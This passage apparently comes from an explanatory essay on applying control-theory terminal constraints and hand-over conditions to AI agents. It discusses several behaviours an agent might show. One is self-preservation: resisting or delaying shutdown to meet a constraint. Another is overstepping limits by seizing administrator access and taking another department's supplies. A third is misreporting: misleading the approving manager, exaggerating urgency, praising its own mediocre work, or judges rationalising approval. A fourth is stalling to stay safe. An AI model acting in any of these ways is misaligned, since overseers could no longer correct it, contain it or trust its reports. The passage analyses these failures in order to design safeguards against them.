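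However, a learned safe set gives no guarantee. ReGuard approved as safe 44% of the actions after which its own recovery policy went on to fail. Training also requires a simulator that reliably signals failures, and each safeguard covers one fixed definition of failure.

### Who takes over?

The theory requires a terminal controller that works from every state in the terminal set. The rest of this section is about whether an AI agent can meet this and similar conditions. Arguments without a cited source are inferences from control theory, not published findings.

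Pandya and colleagues define a situation as safe if some AI policy could keep it safe forever. The AI is therefore its own terminal controller, and the safe set may include situations that only the AI can manage. For a hand-over, the set has to be smaller and contain only situations that a named successor can manage.

A parked car can be left without a successor. The storeroom might pass to a member of staff, who needs the records, the permissions and enough time to use them. An engineering article by Anthropic describes a coding agent that leaves a structured file with the state of the work and the next steps, so that a fresh agent can continue. But if the successor is another copy of the same model, people still depend on that model.

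Ordinary software could also handle the cleanup. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that an outside program record every change an agent makes, so that it can abort the task by restoring earlier versions or taking a compensating action, such as a refund. Such recovery is difficult. When agents in *UndoBench* (2026) received no confirmation that an action had succeeded, trying again duplicated its effect in 512 of 960 trials. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed offered any way to roll back changes, and warns that an agent restored to an earlier state may send a payment twice.

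A company can test the hand-over by stopping the agent without notice and having the staff run the storeroom from the records they find. If they can't, the hand-over condition is too weak.

### Can anyone write the set down?

Some conditions are easy to write down, such as a cart total below $50. *Soteria* (2026) tests the final state of the agent's environment for each task and adds rules about the steps along the way, such as looking up a reservation before cancelling it. But for a broad task, nobody can list everything that might matter to a successor, and the agent may exploit whatever the list omits. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) gives the same warning about safety constraints in general.

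The designer doesn't need the largest safe set. Pek and Althoff's car uses only part of its safe set and occasionally brakes unnecessarily. For an AI agent, a small set might contain the environment as the agent found it, plus the changes the user requested. This would exclude some useful plans but require less foresight from the designer. The set should also leave some margin, since requiring a controller to reach one exact state can make it fragile.

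Any proof depends on the model behind it. In *AI Harness*, Zhong and Zhu (2026) study software that checks an agent's proposed actions and can replace them. They state that all their guarantees are relative to their model of the agent and its tools. They also note that when a tool acknowledges a request, that doesn't prove the request had the intended effect.

### A reason to stay switched on

If a terminal constraint requires an agent to end every plan in a state that is acceptable only while the agent keeps managing it, shutdown would break the constraint. The agent would then have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, even if it cared about nothing beyond its horizon. With a receding horizon, the agent would have this reason again with every new plan.

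Naming an outside successor removes most, but not all, of the problem. Suppose the agent takes five days to move the company's records to a new system, and nobody can use them in the meantime. Shutting the agent down on the third day would leave the records unusable, so it has a reason to delay shutdown until the fifth.

The company could require that someone else be able to take over after every step, not only at the end of the plan. The agent would then build the new system beside the old one and switch over in a single step. Not every task allows this. For example, Pek and Althoff's car always has a fail-safe path, but its computer has to stay on for the few seconds it takes to follow that path.

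Alternatively, the company could lift the constraint whenever a person shuts the agent down. Shutdown would then break no rule, but the agent might have an incentive to provoke someone into switching it off instead of cleaning up. Requiring that a hand-over be possible after every step avoids this incentive, so it is the better choice where the task permits it.

### Extreme measures

A strict constraint works like an infinite penalty. Suppose a delivery fails, and the supplies agent can have three days' stock by the end of its plan only if it obtains administrator access and takes another department's supplies. Every other plan breaks the constraint, so the agent does both, however heavily its objective penalizes this. Its access could also be back to normal by then, and a test of the final state wouldn't reveal what it did.

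Recursive feasibility offers some protection, but only if the agent's model is accurate, and the model didn't predict the failed delivery. Even a planned route to safety can do harm. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that a fail-safe manoeuvre might itself provoke a collision when other road users break the rules.

One reply is to replace the strict constraint with a limited penalty. Obtaining access has a net cost of 0.5 units in the agent's plan. If the penalty for low stock is 0.4 units, the agent accepts the shortage rather than obtain access, but it still restocks whenever ordinary restocking costs less than 0.4. If the penalty is 0.6 units, the agent would obtain access, so the company has to know roughly the net cost of the worst shortcut. All endings inside the set remain equally good, so the penalty doesn't reward the agent for accumulating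 more than it needs.

The company can also forbid certain actions at every step, and accept "stop and tell the purchasing staff" as an ending. Pek and Althoff's car has a similar fallback, as does the vehicle in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), which follows its previous escape plan when it can't find a new one. Current safeguards for language-model agents rarely plan a fallback like this. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveyed safeguards and found none that planned a safe way to continue. They blocked the action, logged it or aborted the task, except for one that could replace a single tool call. But if stopping carries no penalty, an agent may stop too readily. Zhong and Zhu treat staying safe and making progress as separate guarantees, because a system can stay safe by stalling.

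### Persuading the judge

If the terminal constraint is that a manager approves the final state, the agent can meet it by misleading the manager. A short horizon doesn't prevent this, because the approval comes within the horizon. MONA has a similar weakness.

Another of Pandya and colleagues' experiments shows how an agent can learn to influence people to meet a safety condition. ReGuard advised a driver simulated by a language model, and ReGuard's instructions included the correct steering direction. One version of the driver followed advice only if it seemed urgent. With this driver, ReGuard stressed the danger and put the recommended action in capital letters, and the share of safe arrivals rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The advice was meant to prevent a crash, but the training signal depended on the outcome and not on whether the wording was fair, so the same training could reward exaggeration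 if it worked.

Agents may also pass poor work without intending to deceive. Anthropic's article reports that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre. A separate AI judge was easier to make sceptical, and it failed any work below a fixed threshold. But early versions found real faults in the work and then rationalised approving it anyway.

Counting the stock is safer than asking the manager whether the storeroom looks ready. If someone has to judge the result, they can inspect it without reading the agent's account. A constraint also limits what the agent gains by persuasion, because approval beyond the threshold brings no further benefit, whereas a terminal cost based on a manager's rating would reward every further improvement in the manager's opinion.
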